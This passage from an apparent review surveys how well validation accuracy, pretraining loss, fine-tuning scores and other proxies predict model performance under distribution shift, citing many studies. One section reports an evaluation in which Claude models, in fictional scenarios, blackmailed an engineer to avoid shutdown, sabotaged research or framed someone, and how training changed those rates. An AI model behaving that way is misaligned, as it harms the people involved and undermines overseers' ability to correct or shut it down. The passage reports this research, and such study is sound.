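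| Validation examples | Gain in-distribution | Gain on shifted data, $\rho=0.8$ | Gain on shifted data, $\rho=-0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| 4,000 | 2.2 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.8 |

More validation examples from the old source reduce noise, so the team follows the ranking on that source more closely. This improves the choice on both kinds of data when $\rho$ is positive, but worsens it on shifted data when $\rho$ is negative, because the ranking is then misleading.

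## Does the same problem appear in large language models?

Developers of language models usually choose between versions before training is finished, so the measures they use have to predict results after further training, often on other data and tasks. Pretraining loss predicts these results well when the candidates differ widely in size or amount of training data, but in one large comparison it ranked models of equal size backwards. Scores after fine-tuning are a rough guide to the results of the next training stage.

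Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If it gives the correct token probability $p$, the loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. Perplexity is $e$ raised to that average. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, the same as if the model gave 20 tokens equal probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, but can't afford to take every one through all the later stages.

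### Equal loss, different results

Liu, Xie and colleagues showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) that models with equal pretraining loss can differ in how useful they are for later tasks. They generated artificial text from a random grammar, so they knew the lowest loss any model could reach. They then pretrained transformers with 235 million parameters to fill in hidden tokens until the loss was close to that minimum, and trained linear classifiers on the models' internal features to recover hidden parts of each sentence's structure.

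| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Adversarial training added an objective meant to make the features less useful without raising the loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose features are the exact token probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss, but its features were the least useful.

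Liu and colleagues propose flatness as a tie-breaker and measure it by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures. On a third task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Larger models with almost the same loss were also flatter and more accurate.

Ordinary training tends to find the flatter models because of the noise in its gradients. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives a token, then

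$$\nabla^2\ln p=\frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}-(\nabla\ln p)(\nabla\ln p)^\top.$$

When the model's probabilities are exactly right, averaging the first term on the right over the true distribution gives $\sum\nabla^2p=\nabla^2 1=0$. The Hessian of the loss is therefore

$$H=\mathbb E\big[(\nabla\ln p)(\nabla\ln p)^\top\big],$$

which is also the covariance of the gradient noise from single examples. Training is noisiest in the sharpest directions, and this noise persists at the minimum because text is never fully predictable. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it slowly moves the weights along the set of equally good minima towards flatter ones.

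They also prove that the flattest model is the right choice in one artificial case where the data shift. The pretraining text consists of strings with equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the later task is to count the imbalance in random strings. Many one-layer transformers fill in hidden brackets perfectly, some of them by using random features. The flattest one counts brackets, and training on a few examples is very probably enough for its features to solve the new task.

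Outside that proof, the pretraining text and the later tasks in the controlled experiments mostly came from the same source, and real pretraining rarely gets close to the minimum possible loss. Results on real data are less encouraging for any single tie-breaker. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that pretraining loss fell steadily with more data and larger models, while results on chemical tasks varied. Other metrics computed during pretraining did not solve the problem, and the paper suggests testing checkpoints on a small validation set from the task.

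### When longer pretraining makes a model fragile

Developers can also pretrain a model for too long. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on the same instruction-following dataset, the longer-trained version was up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on a set of science questions.

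The public checkpoints had also reached different points in the learning-rate schedule, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training small models, from 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens each. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights, performance dropped more in the models with more pretraining. Perplexity after adding the noise first fell with longer pretraining and then rose.

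The quadratic approximation from the argument for flat minima shows how this can happen. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $d$ in a direction with curvature $\kappa$, the pretraining loss rises by about $\tfrac12 d^2\kappa$. Suppose one checkpoint has a loss of 3.00 and a curvature of 20, while a later one has a loss of 2.95 and a curvature of 40. A change of length 0.05 raises the losses to 3.025 and 3.00, so the later checkpoint is still better. A change of length 0.1 raises them to 3.10 and 3.15, and the order reverses. The base losses are the same in both cases, so they alone can't determine which checkpoint to choose.

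In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining with SAM, the training method that seeks flat minima, reduces forgetting in models with 20 to 150 million parameters. In one comparison, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining but by only 0.1 after SAM, with equal loss on the code. SAM's advantage remained when they compared models with the same pretraining loss.

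They then took a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, with and without SAM. The SAM version had a slightly lower average benchmark score, 42.9 against 43.2. But it lost 31% less performance after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on instruction data. SAM did not reduce the loss after fine-tuning on a music dataset.

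Larger learning rates during pretraining also made the small models flatter and less prone to forgetting, even when those rates raised the pretraining loss. This doesn't contradict the CLIP result, where the suspected cause was a large learning rate during fine-tuning, not pretraining. The curvature that matters is in the direction fine-tuning will take, which developers don't know beforehand, so these experiments do not show that sharpness can rank a pool of checkpoints.

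Weight decay is another setting whose best value depends on the stage at which one measures. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained five groups of models with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on six reasoning tasks. The table compares the best values they tried.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Lowest pretraining loss | Best average after fine-tuning |
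|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Choosing weight decay by pretraining loss gave too low a value in four of the five groups, but not in the group with the largest models. *No Second Run* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between checkpoints of a single model. The average score before fine-tuning fell from 61.41 to 60.76, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 66.22 to 66.83. Differences this small matter mainly when a developer is choosing between neighbouring checkpoints.

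### A reversal among models of equal size

*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest reversal. The researchers made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining on 100 billion tokens, varying the training objective, the mixture of text sources, and how they filtered and labelled the text. They then fine-tuned all 50 and checked how often each proxy had correctly predicted the better model across the 1,225 pairs.

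| Proxy before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved text | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Score on retrieval questions, given five examples | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |

If there are no ties, the first row corresponds to Kendall correlations of −0.34, −0.24 and −0.29. A developer who chose the higher-perplexity model from each pair would have been right more often than one who chose the lower-perplexity model.

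Ordinary perplexity did worse at predicting the better model as the difference in fine-tuned performance grew, so noise between nearly equal models does not explain its errors. The score on retrieval questions, by contrast, was close to chance for the most similar fifth of pairs and right about 90% of the time for the most different fifth.

The mixture of training objectives probably explains much of the reversal. Some variants were trained to predict the next token, and others to reconstruct missing passages. Ordinary perplexity measures next-token prediction, so it favours the first group even if the second is easier to fine-tune. The reversal might not appear among models that all have the same objective. Zeng and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against using perplexity to compare different ways of pretraining, but weaker evidence against using it to track a single training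 run.

Benchmark scores before fine-tuning have a similar weakness. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined open models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with their fine-tuned versions' scores on open-ended medical questions.

Li and colleagues instead gave each base model pairs of answers, one that met every requirement of a task and one that broke some of them. They counted how often the model assigned the better answer a higher probability. A base model may be able to tell the two apart in this way before it can write a good answer. On a test of complex instructions, this score had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the fine-tuned models' results. It was also higher for a model with 4 billion parameters than for an older one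 with 7 billion, which did worse after reinforcement learning.

The improvement is partly due to a closer match between proxy and target, since Li and colleagues took the answer pairs from the same benchmarks they used to score the finished models. The models also differed enormously in size, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among similar models.

### Where loss remains a good predictor

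Other studies found that pretraining loss predicted later results very well. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning experiments covered four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

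Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning. The Spearman correlation had an absolute value of 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning considered and 0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than performance immediately after fine-tuning. The correlations use points on lines fitted to each run, so some of the smoothness comes from the fitting. But a mathematics model with one billion parameters showed the same pattern across 14 checkpoints, trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

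This seems to contradict Springer and colleagues, who found that more pretraining can hurt. However, the mathematics model was trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, whereas the decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. Springer and colleagues also found no decline in a 7-billion-parameter model after 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 430 per parameter. Over the range that Shen and colleagues tested, the gains from pretraining may outweigh the harm from greater fragility. The difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning may also matter.

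Loss also works well for comparing many ways of using the same data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with several methods of stretching limited data, all fell on one curve relating validation loss to results on other tasks. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) chose its training recipes by validation loss alone and ran the benchmarks only at the end. The benchmark results followed similar trends, which is good evidence because the benchmarks had no influence on the choice of recipes.

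Loss is less dependable for ranking models whose losses are close. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight versions of a model with 150 million parameters. All seven versions trained with augmented data had lower loss and higher average accuracy than the baseline, but among those seven, lower loss did not always mean higher accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy, and the individual test scores were noisy.

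Using loss to compare different architectures is also risky. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes a wide 64-layer network that had clearly lower training loss than a narrow 256-layer one but did slightly worse on downstream tasks. As with held-out accuracy in image models, a strong trend across many varied models doesn't guarantee the correct ranking of models that perform similarly. Loss is most trustworthy when models have the same objective and similar architectures, and differ mainly in how much they have learned.

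### Do fine-tuning scores predict the results of reinforcement learning?

At many companies, one team does the fine-tuning and another does the reinforcement learning, so the first team has an incentive to hand over the checkpoint with the highest score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this way of choosing checkpoints on mathematics problems, using hundreds of models and more than a million GPU hours.

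Kang and colleagues tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Mistral NeMo with 12 billion and Qwen3 with 4 billion. In one set of experiments, they varied the number of fine-tuning examples and how many times they trained the model on each. In another, they selected different examples, for instance those with the shortest or longest solutions. They measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning.

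Repeating the same examples often raised the fine-tuning score without improving accuracy after reinforcement learning. Mistral's fine-tuning score kept rising for up to four passes through the data, but its final accuracy stopped improving after two. Training on short solutions raised the fine-tuning score faster than training on randomly chosen ones, but led to lower final accuracy. For Qwen3, extra passes reduced final accuracy, although the model's score after fine-tuning was much higher than before.

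Kang and colleagues propose two other predictors. One is the loss on held-out fine-tuning examples, which rises when the model starts to memorize its training examples. The other is Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers to a problem is correct. If a model produces $n$ answers and $c$ are correct, an unbiased estimate for any $k\le n$ is

$$\text{Pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

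This matters because the reinforcement-learning method they used can learn from a problem only when at least one of the model's answers is correct. Suppose model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 40% of the time. A has higher ordinary accuracy, 50% versus 40%, but its Pass@64 is also 50%, while B's is almost 100%. Training B would therefore produce correct answers to reinforce on almost every problem.

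The table gives the Spearman correlation between each predictor and accuracy after reinforcement learning.

| Models compared | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, different amounts of training | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo, different amounts of training | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, different examples | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Mistral NeMo, different examples | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

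Higher fine-tuning scores usually went with better final results, so the relationship did not reverse here, but the correlation was too weak for choosing reliably between the best checkpoints. Held-out loss is unsuitable for comparing models trained on different sets of examples, because no common held-out set allows a fair comparison.

The table leaves out Qwen3, whose final scores were nearly the same whatever fine-tuning it had. Kang and colleagues tested only mathematical tasks and used only one method of reinforcement learning. Measuring Pass@64 also takes a lot of compute, since it needs at least 64 answers to every problem, and they generated 256 for a stable estimate.

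Held-out loss can be the worse guide when the goal is good performance immediately after fine-tuning. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) examines language-model agents that take a series of steps to answer a question. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after the first pass through the data, but the most successful checkpoint always came from the third pass or later. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues, who also saw accuracy rise while held-out loss got worse. Extra passes can improve a model's immediate performance but leave it with less to gain from reinforcement learning.

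In later experiments too, higher accuracy after fine-tuning did not always lead to better results after reinforcement learning. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares checkpoints of a model with 30 billion parameters after 1, 8 and 16 passes of fine-tuning. The 16-pass checkpoint was more accurate than the 8-pass one, but reinforcement learning eventually collapsed when it started from the 1-pass or 16-pass checkpoint. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), accuracy after fine-tuning had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on just eight corrupted examples that kept only the form of an answer still raised accuracy after reinforcement learning from 35.0% to 69.3%.

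Results from earlier training runs may help where scores fall short. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tries to predict which individual problems a model will get better at in a new run. Gains in an existing checkpoint of the same base model, either fine-tuned or trained with reinforcement learning, correlated at 0.37 with the new run's gains, compared with 0.28 for the best signal from the base model. On a second base model, the figures were 0.28 and 0.16. These correlations are modest, and they are more relevant to choosing training problems than to choosing a checkpoint.

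### Training on cases like the test

Developers also use test scores to judge whether a model behaves safely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes how training changed one such score for Claude, the company's language model. The test places the model in fictional situations where it can reach a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The score is the share of cases in which the model acts unethically, averaged over blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

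Claude Sonnet 4 started with a misbehaviour rate of 22% on the test. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more of this data. But training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of conduct.

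In another dataset, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, in which the assistant faced the dilemma itself and had to act. Yet 3 million tokens of this data lowered the test score as much as 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test. The resulting model also did best overall on misaligned behaviour in the audits. Two models with almost the same score on one test therefore differed on another, much as image classifiers with equal held-out accuracy can differ on shifted data.

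The quality of the advice mattered. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

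These experiments show how one score can become a poor proxy, but they do not test generalization measures in the sense used for sharpness or validation loss. Kutasov and colleagues compared a few kinds of training data, rather than calculating a measure for many models and checking how well it ranked them on shifted data. They also changed the score by training on cases like the test, which is closer to the causal form of Goodhart's law than to a reversal caused by new data. The same score might still be informative for models without such training.

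The audits are proxies too, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover. Evidence from released models agrees with the experiments, although those models also differed in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training instead.

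## What can data from outside the training distribution add?

Data from other places or periods can help a team judge whether held-out accuracy will rank its models well somewhere new. They are less useful for identifying the best model. Without labels from the place of deployment, it is hard to improve on choosing by held-out accuracy, and the model that scores best on labels from one new place can be the wrong choice for another.

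### Holding out a training domain

Many teams have labelled data from several hospitals, cameras or periods. Researchers call each of these sources a domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test bed called DomainBed to compare training methods that aim to work in new domains. It includes three ways of choosing among models trained with different settings:

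- In training-domain validation, the team sets aside part of the data from every training domain, pools these parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool.
- In leave-one-domain-out validation, the team trains one model for each training domain, leaving that domain out, and tests the model on the missing domain. It picks the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrains with them on all the domains.
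- In test-domain validation, also known as oracle selection, the team picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the new domain itself.

For example, suppose staff at each hospital mark slides that contain tumours in their own way. A network that learns the marks might score 95% on pooled validation data but 70% at a hospital it has never seen, while a network that ignores them scores 90% and 80%. Training-domain validation would pick the first network, and leave-one-domain-out validation would pick the second.

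In practice, leaving domains out led to worse model choices on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models on seven image datasets, using each domain in turn as the test domain. They tried 20 random settings for each training method and test domain. The table shows results for empirical risk minimization, which is ordinary training on the pooled data.

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
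|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| Camera-trap photographs | 46.1% | 41.4% | 53.0% |
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 85.5% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| Other four datasets, average | 70.7% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| All seven, average | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |

One likely reason is that each trial model learns from fewer domains than the final model does, so the best settings for one may not suit the other. The average is also noisy because it covers very few domains. If a model's accuracy varies between domains with a standard deviation of 10 points, its average over three domains has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Comparisons between settings are less noisy, because all the settings are tested on the same domains. Leaving domains out also can't help if every training domain contains the same spurious feature and only the new domain reverses it.

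### Comparing training methods fairly

Earlier papers had chosen their settings differently, and some did not explain how. Once every method had the same search and the same selection rule, most specialized methods lost their advantage over ordinary training. With training-domain validation, the best of the 13 alternatives was CORAL, which pushes a network's features towards the same mean and covariance in every domain. It averaged 67.5%, against 66.6% for ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no method gained more than one point under any selection rule, but in their own results CORAL was 1.8 points ahead with leave-one-domain-out validation. They found no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training.

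Their version of ordinary training also slightly beat the best published results on average. That comparison is weaker evidence about selection because some earlier work used smaller networks, and increasing the network from 18 to 50 layers raised average accuracy by 3.7 points.

Results on the coloured digits show how selecting models differently for two methods can create a false advantage. Invariant risk minimization is a training method that looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. With training-domain validation, it scored 52.0% on these digits and ordinary training scored 51.5%. With test-domain validation, it scored 67.7% and ordinary training scored 57.8%. Researchers who tuned the new method on test labels and the baseline on training domains would report a gain of 16.2 points, but a team without test labels would gain half a point.

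Using test labels to choose a model is unfair because the deploying team is assumed not to have them. With unlimited access to those labels, researchers could train on them. DomainBed therefore allows only one test per choice of settings, on the final checkpoint. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) similarly objects to choosing by worst-group accuracy, which it counts as oracle selection for any method presented as not needing group labels.

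Oracle results still show how much better a choice from the same pool could have been. For ordinary training, the difference averaged 2.1 points, and about 90% of it came from the coloured digits and the camera traps. On the other five datasets, better selection would have gained only about 0.3 points.

### Reweighting the validation data

A team often has unlabelled inputs from the new place, such as the scans from Guangzhou. Under covariate shift, it can use them to make its old validation set resemble the new data. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, trace this method, importance-weighted validation, to Sugiyama and colleagues. If $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the densities of the old and new inputs and $\ell$ is a model's loss on an example, then

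$$\mathbb E_T[\ell]=\mathbb E_S[w(X)\,\ell],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

The team can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of being new, the estimated weight is $w(x)=c(x)/(1-c(x))$. The team then multiplies each validation loss by its weight, averages the results and picks the model with the lowest average.

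In the earlier example, model A misclassifies 10% of easy images and 30% of hard ones, while model B misclassifies 15% and 20%. B has the lower error on a validation set with equal numbers of each. If 80% of the new images are easy, easy validation images get a weight of 1.6 and hard ones 0.4. The weighted errors are 14% for A and 16% for B, so the team correctly switches to A.

The formula requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the new data must also occur in the old data. Even when it does, the useful examples may be few. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size,

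$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

If 10 of 1,000 validation examples have a weight of 90 and the rest have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 12. An accuracy near 90% would have a standard error of almost 9 points, which is far too large to compare good models.

Lawal and colleagues had this problem when they used such weights to set the width of prediction intervals. On their two smallest datasets, even a mild shift reduced the effective sample sizes to 7 and 12, and the method often failed to produce a finite interval. Replacing the estimated weights with exact ones did not help, so the cause was the shortage of relevant examples, not errors in the weights.

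Weights also can't correct a concept shift. In one of their datasets, a cheap air-quality sensor calibrated before December had to stay accurate through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, but the season and the sensor's ageing had changed the relation between its readings and the true carbon monoxide level.

### Tuning as the shift grows

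In the same study, Lawal and colleagues tested how far ordinary, unweighted validation can be trusted as a shift becomes more severe. They tuned eight methods for predicting intervals on seven engineering datasets, using only the old data, then checked whether larger improvements over the default settings on validation data meant larger improvements on test data.

The Spearman correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 on in-distribution data, 0.40 under a mild shift (where old and new inputs overlapped) and 0.04 under a severe shift. The tuned version beat the default in 59%, 58% and 49% of cases respectively. On five datasets, the severe shift took the inputs outside the training range. On the other two, it introduced a new type of engine fault or a new season.

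In one of these datasets, the models had to predict the heating needs of buildings with more glass than any in the training data. Two tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 kWh/m² for buildings with 40% glazing, the same value they had learned for 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Validation could not reveal this mistake because no validation building had more than 25% glazing.

Despite the near-zero correlation, there were also large effects in both directions. Using validation to choose one method's similarity function made its score 419% worse on data from a ship's engine but 60% better on the buildings. The exact correlations may not carry over to other problems, because the score measures the quality of intervals, not accuracy, and the 280 comparisons come from seven datasets and are not independent.

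### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A team can also estimate each model's accuracy from its confidence on the new inputs. In a method called average thresholded confidence, the team measures the model's error rate on labelled validation data, then sets a confidence threshold so that the same share of validation examples falls below it. The share of unlabelled new inputs below that threshold is the estimated error rate. For example, if a model has a validation error of 10% and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of validation examples, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of the new inputs fall below 0.7, the model's estimated accuracy on them is 75%.

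The method fails when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose the animal photographs keep the same backgrounds in the same proportions but pair them with different animals, so that the background indicates the correct animal only 30% of the time. A classifier that uses only the background is as confident as before, so its estimated accuracy stays at 90%. The estimate for the shape classifier is 80%, which is correct. Choosing by estimated accuracy therefore selects the worse model, as choosing by held-out accuracy would.

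In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to catch such mistakes using CLIP, an image model pretrained on a much larger dataset. They rescale CLIP's probabilities to match the classifier's as closely as possible on the new inputs, then average the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. To score each input, they multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged probability and sum the results. Finally, they apply the same kind of threshold as before to this score.

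Across 18 collections of shifted images, the new method's estimates were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. Average thresholded confidence was off by 8.5 points, ranging from 2.5 on natural variants of ImageNet to 19.5 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. A form of importance weighting was off by 13.8. When random probabilities replaced CLIP's, the new method was still off by only 8.1 points, so CLIP helped less than these figures suggest. The new method with CLIP also did badly on handwritten digits, where it was off by 12.4 points, while the classifier's average confidence was off by only 2.0.

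These are errors in estimated accuracy, and the main experiments do not test whether the estimates can be used to choose good models. If the errors differ from model to model, the estimates cannot show which of two models is better when their accuracies are only a point or two apart.

### Agreement between networks

Comparing two networks' predictions requires no labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer, for many pairs of networks on both in-distribution and shifted data. They plotted the two values for each pair against each other on the probit scale, as Miller and colleagues had done for accuracy. When accuracy followed a straight line, agreement usually did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

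| Shifted data | $R^2$ for accuracy | $R^2$ for agreement | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Later satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Camera-trap photographs | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Lymph-node patches | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

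A team can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no new labels, and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted data from held-out accuracy. For the foggy images, a held-out accuracy of 90% gives an estimate of 81% from the agreement line, compared with 80% from the true accuracy line. On CIFAR-10.2, the same calculation gives 80%, compared with 76% from the accuracy line, so the estimate can be off by several points even when the line fits tightly.

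If the slope is positive, the estimates rank models in the same order as held-out accuracy, so choosing by either gives the same model. Agreement does help the team check whether to trust that choice. On the lymph-node patches, the agreement line is poor, which is a correct sign that held-out accuracy may be misleading, but the team can't use it to decide which network to use instead.

The matching slopes appear only for neural networks. Baek and colleagues found that for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods, agreement could follow a different line from accuracy. Networks may also share a mistake, since candidates that all rely on the same background may keep agreeing with each other after it stops being informative. Baek and colleagues left for later work the cases where a warning would matter most, in which accuracy on shifted data falls as held-out accuracy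 rises.

### Which measures help?

*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) compared many measures on the same networks. The researchers trained about 12,000 networks in the ordinary way on three DomainBed datasets: rotated handwritten digits, and two collections of images that differ in origin or style. For each set of training domains, they drew 100 random combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and, for the larger networks, dropout. They used half of each new domain's data to calculate the measures and the other half to find the true error.

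Vedantam and colleagues first tested Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which adds held-out error, the divergence between the two domains and the joint error. They calculated the last two terms from each network's own features, so these terms could affect the ranking, unlike in the earlier example. The bound was loose mainly because the divergence was large. A classifier could easily use the features to tell the domains apart, even though a single classifier could have labelled both domains well.

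With the pairwise form of the divergence, which is based on disagreements between pairs of classifiers, the full bound had a Spearman correlation of about 0.5 with error in the new domain. But calculating the joint error term requires labels from that domain, and without that term the correlation fell to about 0.15. Held-out error alone had a correlation of 0.71, so adding the divergence to it made the forecast much worse.

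They then tried measures with less theory behind them. Output entropy is high when a network spreads its probability over several classes. Fisher alignment measures how similar the directions of weight change that most affect the outputs are on old and new inputs. The Jacobian norm measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the input. The mixup measure is the distance between the network's output on a blend of two inputs and the same blend of its outputs on each input. Feature distance compares the distributions of features in the two domains.

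The table gives Spearman correlations with error in the new domain. For the last two columns, Vedantam and colleagues combined each measure with held-out error in a regression. They fitted the regression either once for all the datasets and domains or separately for each set of domains.

| Measure | Needs new inputs? | Alone | With held-out error, one rule | With held-out error, separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
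| Held-out error | no | 0.71 | – | – |
| Output entropy, new inputs | yes | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Output entropy, training inputs | no | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fisher alignment | yes | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Jacobian norm | depends on version | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Path norm | no | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Feature distance, Gaussian kernel | yes | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Mixup | yes | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
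| Divergence, pairwise | yes | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Divergence, simple | yes | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Sharpness | no | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Feature distance, mean and covariance | yes | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Only output entropy on new inputs did better than held-out error by itself. With one rule for all domains, three of the eleven measures improved on held-out error: entropy on new inputs, the Jacobian norm, and the distance between feature means and covariances. Sharpness and the path norm, which use only the trained model and old data, added almost nothing.

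The results in the last column look better, but a team could not have fitted those rules in advance, because fitting them requires the true errors of many models in the new domain. The results do show that several measures contain useful information, but how to interpret it changes from one domain to another.

Entropy's advantage came entirely from the rotated digits, where its correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.74 for held-out error. Held-out error had the higher correlation on the other two datasets, at 0.63 compared with 0.56 and 0.73 compared with 0.66. The Jacobian norm's correlation was 0.83 on the digits and about zero on the others. Vedantam and colleagues suggest that entropy helps partly because it distinguishes between new domains. For example, when networks are trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees, their predictions are less confident at 0 degrees than at 15, and they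 also make more mistakes at 0. Entropy therefore helps a team predict how well its models will do at a new site, but not necessarily which model to use there.

### One labelled set may not stand for another

A team might have a small labelled set from outside the training data, but not from every place where it will use the model. In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, Hanson and Jha (2026) tested how well such a set represents other places. Their models classify images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera that photographs the gut.

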